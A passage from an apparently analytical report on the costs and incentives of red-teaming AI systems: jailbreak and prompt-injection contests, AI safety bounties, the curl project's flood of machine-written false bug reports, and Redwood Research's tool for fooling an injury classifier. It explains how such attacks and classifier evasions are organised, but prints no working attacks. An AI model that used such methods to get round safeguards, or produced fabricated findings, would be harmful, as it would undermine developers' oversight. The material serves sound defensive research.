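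A sponsor could test this by having the same people attack an unchanged target under two schemes, such as an hourly wage with and without a bonus, and comparing the number of distinct validated failures per paid hour. Using the same people would keep differences in skill from distorting the result. But if Santy and colleagues are right, people who lose a bonus will try less hard than if they had never had one. Half the group should therefore start with the bonus and half without it, and the sponsor should compare the two halves in the first period before looking at the results after the switch.

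## Prize competitions

In a prize competition, the entrants bear the cost of failed attempts, whereas a sponsor who hires adversaries pays that cost itself. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) describes a main feature of any contest as the fact that all competitors bear some cost, whether or not they win.

Wages therefore drop out of the cost formula, and the prize pool, M, takes their place. If R is what the organiser spends on running the models and judging entries, S is the set-up cost and N is the number of validated fooling examples, then:

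Cost per validated fooling example = (M + R + S) ÷ N

Because the prize pool M is fixed, each additional success lowers the average price paid for one. If the target is strong, the sponsor gets fewer examples for about the same money. The closing date limits the sponsor's spending, but it also ends participants' incentive to attack, whereas a standing offer keeps that incentive.

### More entrants, less effort from each

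An average entrant can expect to win the prize pool divided by the number of entrants, so doubling the number of entrants for the same pool halves the expected winnings. In the $40,000 Gray Swan contest, 464 people took part, so the average was $86.

In a simple model usually credited to the economist Gordon Tullock, entrants compete for one prize of M dollars, and each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total hours worked. An hour of anyone's time is worth c dollars, and people stop working when another hour would add less than that to their expected winnings. With n equally able entrants, each works M × (n − 1) ÷ (n² × c) hours.

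If the prize is $10,000 and entrants value their time at $20 an hour, two entrants work 125 hours each (250 in total), ten work 45 hours each (450), and a hundred work about five hours each (495). The total never exceeds 500 hours, which is how much work $10,000 would buy at that wage. If entrants calculate correctly and care only about money, a contest is no cheaper than hiring. It becomes cheaper when they overestimate their chances or want something besides the prize.

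Xconomy (2009) quotes Karim Lakhani, who studies contests at Harvard Business School, as saying that people in most competitions spend far more than they can win back. They also compete for status, to learn from rivals and for fun. Forbes' Bosnian-language article *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard who started for fun. He entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's Arena in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge.

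Extra entrants have a benefit that the simple model leaves out. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 software contests and found that more rivals reduced everyone's incentive to work but raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more on predictable problems, while adding competitors improved the overall result on highly uncertain ones.

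If this carries over from software, a sponsor looking for an unknown way to break a strong model should open the competition to everyone, because nobody can predict who will find it. A sponsor who wants several hundred variations on a known weakness may do better with fewer competitors.

Strong and weak entrants also react differently to competition. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, examined 2,775 contestants in 755 algorithm-writing contests that assigned people at random. Most did worse as the field grew, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory that all entrants would reduce their effort. It suggests that strong competitors have to work harder to win in a larger field because it is likely to contain a better rival.

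### One large prize or many small ones

In Moldovanu and Sela's model, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', the greatest effort wins, and the organiser wants as much total effort as possible. If each additional hour is no harder for a contestant than the one before, putting all the money into a single first prize produces the most effort. If each hour is harder than the last, perhaps because people tire, several prizes may produce more.

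A second prize encourages people of middling or low ability, who have a better chance of coming second than first. It also makes the most able people try less hard, because they lose less by missing first place. Moldovanu and Sela compare a single prize to an exam in which the top student gets an A and everyone else fails. Most students would not bother to study for such an exam.

The model fixes the number of contestants, so it doesn't test the usual advice that one large prize draws specialists and many small ones draw a broad crowd. The advice is plausible, because a beginner with one chance in a thousand of winning $20,000 can expect only $20, while a $100 prize for a first success is within reach. In the model, the organiser also cares about total effort, whereas a sponsor looking for one universal jailbreak cares only about the best entry.

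*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) shows that a single prize produces the most effort when extreme luck is rare, and that splitting the money among several prizes works better when it is common. Extreme luck may be common in adversarial contests, since one discovery can let a contestant break dozens of scenarios.

The March and April 2025 contest on AI agents combined several types of prize, which Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes in full. A "break" is a success that the judges accept.

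| What the organisers rewarded | Total | How they divided it |
|---|---|---|
| Most distinct breaks | $86,000 | Ranked prizes for the top 40 to 100 entrants |
| Every break | $45,000 | Three pools of $15,000, shared equally per break |
| First to achieve all of a week's target failures on one model | $25,800 | $300 each |
| Most harmless requests that a model wrongly refused | $10,000 | $500 each for 20 people |
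| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | $100 each for 50 people |

The shared pools work like OpenAI's pooled bounty, except that each break earns a share. In the organisers' example, 3,000 breaks would earn $5 each. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted, so each would earn at least $1. Entrants had to win at least $100 across all prize types to get paid, though smaller winnings carried over to later contests. At $1 per break, a casual entrant with no other winnings would have needed 100 breaks.

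### What the main contests paid for

Anthropic ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 to test filters meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer a forbidden question at each of eight levels. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with one universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chats in total.

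Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal one, and the other two each used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams a total of $55,000, almost twice the $30,000 in the two advertised prizes. An advertised sum therefore limits spending only if the sponsor is willing to pay nothing to people who succeed but are not first.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences for AI agents in a contest organised by two people from HackAPrompt, a series of AI hacking competitions. The contest had 40 challenges and more than 500 participants. Whoever had the shortest working entry on a challenge held a $200 prize until someone submitted a shorter one. The top seven scorers shared another $14,600, including $8,000 for first place. Competitors beat every challenge, including some on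 which an automated attacker had failed.

The paper reports a total of $20,000, but $200 for each of 40 challenges plus $14,600 comes to $22,600. Either the total is rounded or about 13 challenges had no $200 prize.

The least conventional case is a game in which players tried to talk an AI agent into giving up the money it controlled. Stormrae (2026), a company that sells this kind of testing, describes it in a press release. Five of the 14,959 participants succeeded and shared more than $28,000. Players paid for their attempts, and 70% of that money went into the prize pool, so the entrants funded the prizes themselves. The release compares the game with the Generative Red Team Challenge at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, which it says drew roughly 2,500 people, but the company has a commercial interest in both participation figures.

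The table includes two Gray Swan contests for comparison. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the results of the 2025 contest, which had five types of prize. Dziemian and colleagues analysed the later one.

| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Prize money | Successes | Prize money per entrant | Prize money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 | $55,000 | 4 winning teams | $162 | $13,750 |
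| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | $171,800 | Over 62,000 | About $86 | $2.77 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Over 500 | Not stated | $20,000 | At least 635 | Under $40 | Under $32 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | $40,000 | 8,648 | $86 | $4.63 |
| Stormrae, 2026 | 14,959 | 64,526 | Over $28,000 | 5 | About $2 | About $5,600 |

The figure of 635 is the sum of the successes that Nasr and colleagues report for particular defences, so the true total is higher. It also includes attacks that made the agent do something harmful but earned no points because they left the user's own task unfinished.

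The last column ranges from $2.77 to $13,750 mainly because the organizers counted different things. Anthropic's winners each had to get through eight levels of a defended system, while Gray Swan counted every success against any of 22 models.

Some contests produce material that stays useful after they end. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams first built defences to protect a secret and then attacked one another's. Of 163 registered teams, 35 broke at least one defence. The attack phase produced 137,063 chats, which the organisers published with labels. They gave cash prizes and travel grants for the three best attacks and the three best defences, so the same budget also bought 44 working defences.

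*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by Microsoft and two universities, in which 839 participants wrote 208,095 distinct prompts to attack an e-mail assistant. The researchers now use the prompts to test newer models. One model trained specifically to resist such attacks still failed on 32% of the prompts, although models of this kind fail on about 5% of earlier tests.

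Prizes have since grown. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, announced a $100,000 contest that ran from 31 August to 29 September. Gray Swan followed in October with its $300,000 relaunch, with new scenarios every week until 2 November, according to Kahn. In December, Gray Swan (2026) said its community had more than 23,000 red-teamers. Its chief executive had cited about 15,000 in October, but he was counting people on the Arena's chat server, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

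### What prize money per success leaves out

A success in the late-2025 contest cost $4.63, compared with the $52 that Zhang and colleagues paid per success when they hired specialists, but the specialists' price includes their time. If each of the 67,634 entries that contestants sent to the judges took three minutes, the specialists' average per attack, contestants spent about 3,400 hours and the prize pool came to about $12 an hour. If all 271,588 attempts took that long, it came to about $3 an hour. At the specialists' rate, the contestants' time would have cost between $470,000 and $1.9 million.

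The organiser's own costs are missing too. If running the target model cost five cents per attempt (an invented price), the 1.8 million attempts in the earlier Gray Swan contest would have cost $90,000, more than half the prize money. Staff also built 44 simulated scenarios, and government experts in the UK and US reviewed appeals.

The cost gap with hired specialists narrows when only distinct failures are counted, meaning one per pair of model and scenario. In that contest, every model failed in every scenario, so if all 22 models faced all 44 scenarios, entrants found 968 distinct failures, at about $177 each in prize money. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks per pair and ended up with 2,679, an average of seven. That implies about 380 distinct failures, at roughly $105 each. Zhang and colleagues, who hired specialists, paid about $202. The targets and rules differed,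 but a sponsor who wants distinct failures shouldn't expect a contest to be ten times cheaper than hiring specialists.

Successes against strong targets also cost more than the average. Dividing the $40,000 pool equally among attempts gives about 15 cents per attempt. At that rate, a success cost less than $2 in prize money against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $30 against Claude Opus 4.5.

Sponsors can share these costs because the same entrants attack several companies' models. But in the late-2025 contest, each developer received only the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, while the British and American government institutes received everything. About 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 produced roughly 60 successes, which would be a very small training set.

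### Duplicates, scripts and points

Entrants will reuse attacks that work. Gray Swan's spring 2025 rules limited this by counting only one break per person for each scenario and model, and by banning entrants from sharing attacks until 30 days after the contest. Neither rule stops a person from using one template in every scenario, or two people from finding the same trick independently.

Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies before counting, so a copy with one changed character would still have been counted. They also noted that some participants may have made a large number of attempts with a single strategy, but left these in because they saw no clearly right way to remove them. Successes against three models rose sharply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and started reusing it.

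One remedy is to pay for originality. At a small DEF CON contest in 2025, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that a panel of judges found most interesting. It is practical for people to judge a few hundred entries this way, but not 62,000.

Scripted submissions are harder to detect than copied ones. The spring 2025 rules required people to write every submission by hand and forbade second accounts, which the $100 newcomer prizes would otherwise have encouraged. Nasr and colleagues suspected that some of their entrants had sent spam, possibly with an automated script. Like rushed paid work, spam makes the target look more robust than it is.

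The scoring rule also shapes what entrants look for. Nasr and colleagues gave 5,000 points for each challenge beaten, minus the number of tokens (word fragments) in the entry. Cutting an entry from 100 tokens to 80 gained 20 points, while beating a new challenge with a 100-token entry gained 4,900, so the ranked prizes mostly rewarded beating more challenges. The $200 prizes rewarded only short entries. Nasr and colleagues say the length penalty encouraged innovation, but a real attacker rarely has a reason to save 20 tokens, and entrants who spend hours shortening an attack have less time to find another.

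The 2024 capture-the-flag contest instead favoured attackers who needed the fewest attempts. This scoring discourages spam but also penalises persistence, which a sponsor may want to measure.

If all successes earn the same, entrants drift toward easy targets. In the late-2025 contest, the most vulnerable model received 19,600 attempts and the most robust 12,000, although most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Microsoft says its e-mail contest countered this by awarding more points for harder levels. The $300 prizes for being first to break a model had a similar effect, and perhaps a similar purpose, since they paid the same for a strong model as for a weak one.

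Appeals also bias the count of successes upward. Both Gray Swan and Nasr and colleagues used automatic judging, with human review for entrants who disputed a rejection. Entrants have good reason to appeal when the judge wrongly rejects a success but none when it wrongly accepts a failure, so the review corrects only wrongful rejections. Before turning the spring 2025 entries into a benchmark, the organisers put them through a stricter automated judge.

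### Why contest results are a poor guide to real attacks

Contest success rates depend on what entrants already know when they attack a target. The organisers of the spring 2025 contest added OpenAI's o3 model late and warned that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Nasr and colleagues ran the same task on six models with and without a filter that screens incoming text for attacks. On five of the six, entrants succeeded more often with the filter on, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have made the models easier to attack. More likely, different people entered the two challenges, or some had learned from one before trying the other. To compare two defences, a sponsor should assign entrants to them at random.

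Contestants also have advantages that criminals usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues let them read the agent's whole conversation and told them exactly which harmful action to cause, details that a real attacker would have to find out. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

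In other ways, contestants are weaker than the attackers a sponsor fears. They have only a few weeks, stand to win $86 on average, and must reveal whatever they find. Someone with a reliable way to steal from users could earn more by keeping it secret, so a contest may miss the methods that matter most.

Organisers are trying to make the tests more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, says the $300,000 contest targets agents in the software their customers use, and calls it the most realistic challenge so far. It also lists six earlier rounds of Gray Swan's agent contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeating a contest keeps the attacks and models current, but the scenarios and participants change each round, so organisers would need to include one unchanged model in every round to tell whether the others had improved.

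## Standing bounties for safeguard failures

Unlike a prize competition, a bounty has no closing date, which suits a developer that keeps changing its models and filters. It also has no fixed prize pool, so the sponsor pays more as more reports qualify.

As in a contest, wages drop out of the cost formula. The sponsor still pays the reward (b), the cost of assessing each report (k), and set-up (S), spread over N validated failures:

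Cost per validated failure = b + k ÷ v + S ÷ N

Here v is the share of submitted reports that turn out to be real. It excludes attempts that entrants abandon, because the sponsor doesn't have to assess them. The sponsor sets b directly but can influence v only through its rules on what counts, who may enter and how entrants must prove a finding.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all of a set of ten biological and chemical safety questions. The prompt had to work in a new conversation without setting off moderation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts could win $10,000. These rules make a claim easy to check, because staff can paste the prompt into a new conversation and ask the ten questions.

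According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), the company accepted applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025, and testing began the next day. OpenAI invited red-teamers it already trusted and also sought researchers experienced in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Entrants had to keep their prompts, the model's replies and all communications confidential.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions, all on biology, and limited testing to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, an application for OpenAI's coding agent. The top reward was still $25,000, but the terms no longer listed a prize for using several prompts. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of clearing each question would clear all ten questions 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time. But the questions, the model and its safeguards had also changed,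 so the two rewards were for different tasks.

Both offers had end dates and paid the top reward only to the first person to succeed, so they were effectively small prize competitions. The biology bounty became a standing offer only in July 2026, when OpenAI made it a continuing programme with a $50,000 reward and dropped the application deadline. GPT-5.5 stayed eligible until 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 counted. OpenAI did not state in the announcement whether a second person to find a universal jailbreak would also earn $50,000, which matters to anyone deciding whether to start.

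A bounty reward, unlike a success bonus for hired staff, has to cover unsuccessful hours too. At the $139 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid specialists, the old reward of $25,000 covers about 180 hours and the new reward of $50,000 covers about 360. A specialist who expects a one-in-ten chance of winning should therefore stop after about 18 hours at the old reward and 36 at the new one. Reputation adds little to the reward if the winner isn't allowed to describe the attack.

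### Anthropic's terms

Under rules dated 16 March 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic shares the questions only with people it has accepted into the programme, which HackerOne hosts. They can submit reports at any time.

Anthropic sets the amount on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. A jailbreak that gets partial answers can therefore earn a bounty under the ordinary rules, whereas OpenAI pays for partial successes at its discretion. But entrants can't see Anthropic's rubric, so they have to guess how much an imperfect result will earn. Paying for each novel jailbreak keeps later entrants interested after the first success, although Anthropic has to judge which jailbreaks are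 new.

Accepted entrants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced public model with its current filters. They don't have to recover the cost of access from the reward, and an attack that succeeds on the copy is likely to work on the real product too.

Entrants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part. Without permission, they may not publish any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or describe the questions or filters. Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because a variation on a fixed attack may still work. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic grades fairly.

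Anthropic's maximum bounty has risen over time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists earlier maximums of $15,000 in August 2024, for an offer that also covered cybersecurity, and $25,000 in May 2025. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge was a separate contest. The increase might reflect stronger safeguards, greater concern about misuse or competition for skilled people, but the published terms don't show which.

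### Programmes that exclude jailbreaks

Most people who find a jailbreak can't sell it to the developer. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks and refers interested researchers to the company's occasional private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). The public programme covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Results that don't qualify include rude language and information easily found with a search engine. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for fixing them.

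The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI companies in mid-2025. Anthropic was the only one with a paid bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google paid for reports of some kinds of AI abuse but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta limited rewards to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no programme. OpenAI had offered early access for safety testing but had announced no payments. OpenAI's biology bounty began soon afterwards, so the comparison is out of date for at least that company.

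OpenAI's reason for the exclusion, as quoted in the forum essay, is that disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". A developer can usually correct a coding mistake in one place. To stop a jailbreak, it may have to retrain a model or a filter, and the attack may work again after small changes. If the developer paid for every prompt that produced one forbidden reply, it could pay repeatedly for the same weakness. Requiring a universal jailbreak avoids much of this repeated payment.

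The table compares the AI safety programmes. Applicants to the private ones sign confidentiality agreements.

| Programme | What earns the top reward | Who may enter | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology, August 2025 | First prompt to clear ten questions on GPT-5 | Invited people and accepted applicants | $25,000 |
| OpenAI biology, April 2026 | First prompt to clear five questions on GPT-5.5 | Invited people and accepted applicants | $25,000 |
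| OpenAI biology, July 2026 | Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6, or of GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Novel universal jailbreak with detailed biological answers | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | Serious, reproducible harm, such as a hijacked agent | Public | $7,500 |

Vetting keeps the questions out of circulation and reduces the number of weak reports. But a rule based on professional experience could exclude people like the Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's original Arena. The essay suggests letting people without credentials prove themselves in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

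### Rewards for flaws in software

The largest advertised sums are for mistakes in a company's code, such as one that lets a stranger take over a user's account. OpenAI pays for these through a separate security bounty. In November 2026 it raised the maximum to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Base rewards go up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and $100,000 for exceptional findings.

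Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how OpenAI calculates its top reward of $171,925. OpenAI multiplies the $100,000 base by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, then adds a loyalty bonus for established researchers. The first two multipliers bring the reward to $149,500, so the loyalty multiplier must also be 1.15.

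Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's other example, a flaw that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 maximum with the same three bonuses. A newcomer who found the flaw in an older feature and didn't earn the quality bonus would get at most $30,000. Both totals are illustrations, not payments OpenAI has made.

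The quality bonus rewards a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which makes the report easier for the sponsor to assess. On a $30,000 base it is worth $4,500, probably enough to justify several extra hours of work. The loyalty bonus gives researchers a reason to avoid sending in weak reports that could hurt their standing. OpenAI also applied the new rates to unpaid reports and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days, so those researchers didn't lose money by reporting early. Without such a rule, anyone who expects an increase has a reason to withhold a finding.

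A sponsor could use the same bonuses for jailbreaks as for software bugs. A software bug report leads to a particular repair, whereas a jailbreak report may provide training data and evidence about a whole set of safeguards, but the developer may be unable to eliminate the weakness completely.

### Criticism of OpenAI's safety bounty

By early June 2026, the forum essay had criticised OpenAI's public safety bounty for paying too little and explaining too little. According to the essay, OpenAI had rewarded six reports since July 2025, about one every two months, and payments over the latest three months averaged $250, the programme's minimum.

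The critic favours the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. Other possibilities are that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI announced the public programme only in March 2026, so low awareness could explain much of the early record. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing the number of submissions and the reasons for rejecting them.

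The critic also objects to a rule that a failure must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. An attack that works one time in ten is still dangerous, because it would hijack about a hundred agents if a thousand read the same malicious message. But the critic overstates the rule. OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% threshold to attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent, and does not state it for every category. The essay also quotes programme rules under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their effects are serious and the researcher can show that they weren't a fluke.

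A high success-rate threshold makes reports cheaper to check. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, while one that works a tenth of the time needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance. When a program can run and judge the test, the extra runs cost very little, so a sponsor could accept a lower success rate and adjust the reward for severity. The threshold saves more money when an expert has to read each reply.

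The critic wants OpenAI to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the amounts paid. This would help researchers avoid wasted work and make it harder for a company to reject valid claims. The essay also suggests using language models to grade public submissions. That might work for an initial sort, but people would still have to remove the grader's false alarms.

The essay received no early comments on the forum, from OpenAI or anyone else. In July OpenAI removed the end date from its biology programme and doubled the reward. The critic had noted the programme's short duration, but the announcement did not mention the criticism. Neither change made decisions in the safety bounty more transparent.

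### The flood of machine-written reports

curl is a free program for transferring data that many other products include. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains why the project stopped paying for security reports on 31 January 2026. Since April 2019 the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, an average of at least $1,150 each. Researchers had once been right in more than 15% of their reports, but in 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%. Many reports were plausible-looking text from AI systems about problems that didn't exist, and volunteers and staff had to spend hours disproving them.

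Suppose, for illustration, that assessing a report costs $100. The project then spends $667 on assessment for each real vulnerability if 15% of reports are confirmed, and $2,000 if 5% are. With an average reward of $1,150 included, the drop in the confirmation rate raises the total cost per vulnerability from about $1,820 to $3,150, even though the value of each vulnerability and the reward for finding it are unchanged.

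AI tools also changed the incentives for people who submit reports. If a speculative report has a 1% chance of earning $1,150, it is worth $11.50 on average. That is poor pay for a day's work, but someone who can produce the report in five minutes with an AI system would average $138 an hour. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes documentation in which the curl project blamed bounties for "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

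Stenberg considered charging people a small fee to submit a report. A refundable fee would make speculative reports less attractive, since a $20 deposit would turn the $11.50 expected gain into a loss. But he thought international payments and disputes would create more work, and that a fee would discourage some people with real findings.

Money can't fully explain the flood of reports. HackerOne's figures showed that the number of reports to similar projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. What happened after curl stopped paying also makes the role of money less clear.

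| Period | Reward | Where people reported | Volume | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | At least twice the 2024 rate | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower than before | Not published |
| From March 2026 | No | HackerOne | By May, twice the 2025 rate | Above 11% on average in 2026 |

In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg reported the February drop but suspected that the move to GitHub, a code-sharing site, might have caused some of it. The project returned to HackerOne in March without restoring the reward. He then reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem but reports were arriving faster than before. By late May, according to *The pressure* (2026), the project was receiving more than one detailed report a day, and he was spending nearly all his time on them.

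Stenberg (2026) puts the confirmed share above 11% and reports that about 43% of the year's earlier reports described ordinary bugs with no security consequences. Removing the reward may have discouraged dishonest reporters, but better AI tools probably also improved the reports. The project had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the confirmed share understates the recovery in quality.

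Even accurate reports can overwhelm a small team. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 24 October 2026) described about ten new reports a day. The curl project responded by handling minor vulnerabilities in public from 26 October, so that more people could help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says that over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be identified as less than high severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the published flaws. An AI developer could hardly publish a working method for extracting biological weapons information in the same way.

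Other programmes came under similar pressure. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts bounties for OpenAI and others, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false alarms or poor machine-written findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused payments. HackerOne attributed the pause to researchers now finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them.

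Private jailbreak bounties have some protection against this because the sponsor chooses the entrants, gives them a fixed set of questions and can test a claimed method directly. Public safety bounties are more exposed because someone has to judge whether each unfamiliar scenario would cause real harm. Their sponsors should therefore require a demonstration that staff can run, limit how many unresolved reports one person may have, and budget for assessment before advertising a reward.

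### Does a larger reward bring more reports?

A sponsor considering a higher reward needs to know how many extra valid reports it would bring. Suppose a $25,000 reward produces four qualifying reports a year, for $100,000. If doubling the reward brings a fifth report, the total rises to $250,000, so the extra report costs $150,000. If doubling the reward also doubles the number of reports, the total rises to $400,000, and each of the four extra reports costs $75,000. In both cases, an extra report costs more than the $50,000 reward because the sponsor also pays the higher reward for the original four.

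The response to a larger reward is likely to vary with the kind of failure. Doubling the reward may persuade skilled people to leave other work, but it can't quickly increase the number of people who understand both biology and AI safeguards. It may also attract many more weak submissions, since these take little skill. Sponsors should count valid reports separately from total reports, because a reward that doubles total reports but barely changes the number of valid ones mainly adds to the cost of assessment.

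curl's experience is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Reports fell when the project stopped paying, then rose far above their old level with no reward on offer. The project changed its reporting site twice, and AI tools improved throughout. An analyst who compared only January with February would conclude that money mattered enormously, while one who compared 2025 with October 2026 might conclude that it didn't matter at all.

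OpenAI could produce better evidence from changes to its own rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that the company rewarded 209 security submissions between April 2023 and March 2025, about nine a month. It then raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, and increased many rewards again in November 2026. Comparing valid reports before and after each increase would not separate the effect of money from that of new products and better tools. OpenAI would learn much more by raising rewards for a randomly chosen half of its products for six months and comparing the two halves. Some researchers would switch to the higher-paid half, so the company would also need to check whether the total number of valid reports had risen.

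### What an unclaimed reward shows

If nobody claims a reward, the sponsor knows only that no entrant submitted a qualifying report. Entrants may have searched hard and failed, or barely searched. They may also have found something that just missed qualifying, or kept a successful method to themselves because they could sell it or didn't want to sign the agreement.

How much an unclaimed bounty shows about a safeguard depends on how many hours people spent trying to break it. If skilled people search for 1,000 hours without success, and successes arrive at a steady average rate, the true rate is probably no higher than about one every 333 hours. After 60 hours without success, the limit is about one every 20 hours. Readers can't calculate this limit if the sponsor reports only that the reward went unclaimed. Anthropic estimated the hours people spent on an earlier bounty, which makes that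 result easier to interpret.

The calculation also assumes that the target stayed the same. When OpenAI moved its biology bounty from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, hours spent on the old model were not direct evidence about the new one. A continuing programme needs to record effort separately for each model and each major change to its filters.

A claimed reward is firmer evidence, since it proves at least one qualifying failure exists. But the amount paid doesn't show how much work it took to find the failure. One person might win $50,000 after an afternoon's work, while another might spend 400 hours and earn nothing. OpenAI didn't state in its July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier biology rewards, and it could have doubled the reward either way.

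A sponsor can test whether its bounty attracts a serious search by including an older target with a known universal jailbreak, without telling entrants which target it is. If nobody breaks either target, the unclaimed reward for the new one is poor evidence that its safeguards are strong.

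## Software that makes human adversaries faster

A sponsor has little control over how people search for failures in a contest or bounty, but can give hired adversaries better software. In the cost formula, software can shorten each attempt or raise the share that succeed. Some programs show the person which parts of an input affect the target model most. Others draft whole examples for the person to accept, edit or reject.

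### Showing where the target is sensitive

Redwood Research built a rewriting tool for the contractors who attacked its injury filter. The filter scored each passage on how likely it was to contain an injury. Contractors started with a passage that contained one and rewrote it, keeping the injury, until the score fell below a set limit. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements from a language model, ranked by how far each would lower the score. Contractors could also type their own changes, and they saw the new score immediately.

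Ziegler and colleagues reproduce one 23-minute session step by step. The classifier's score fell from 0.67 to 0.002. Each round of suggested words lowered it, but the person's own edits twice raised it. The software could find weaknesses in the classifier, but a person had to keep the story readable and make sure it still described an injury.

In a small experiment, contractors attacked the original filter and a version that had been through three rounds of adversarial training, each with and without the tool. The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

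| Version of the filter | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| Adversarially trained | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

The tool cut the time per success by 35% (7 minutes) against the baseline and by 41% (18 minutes) against the trained filter. The 44-minute figure, for the trained filter without the tool, is the least certain of the four times, and its interval would put the saving anywhere from 5 to 41 minutes. At $15 an hour, 18 minutes are worth $4.50 and 7 minutes are worth $1.75. If the tool cost $10,000 to build (an invented price), it would pay for itself after about 2,200 successes against the trained filter, or about 5,700 against the baseline. Such a tool is therefore a better investment when the target is already hard to fool.

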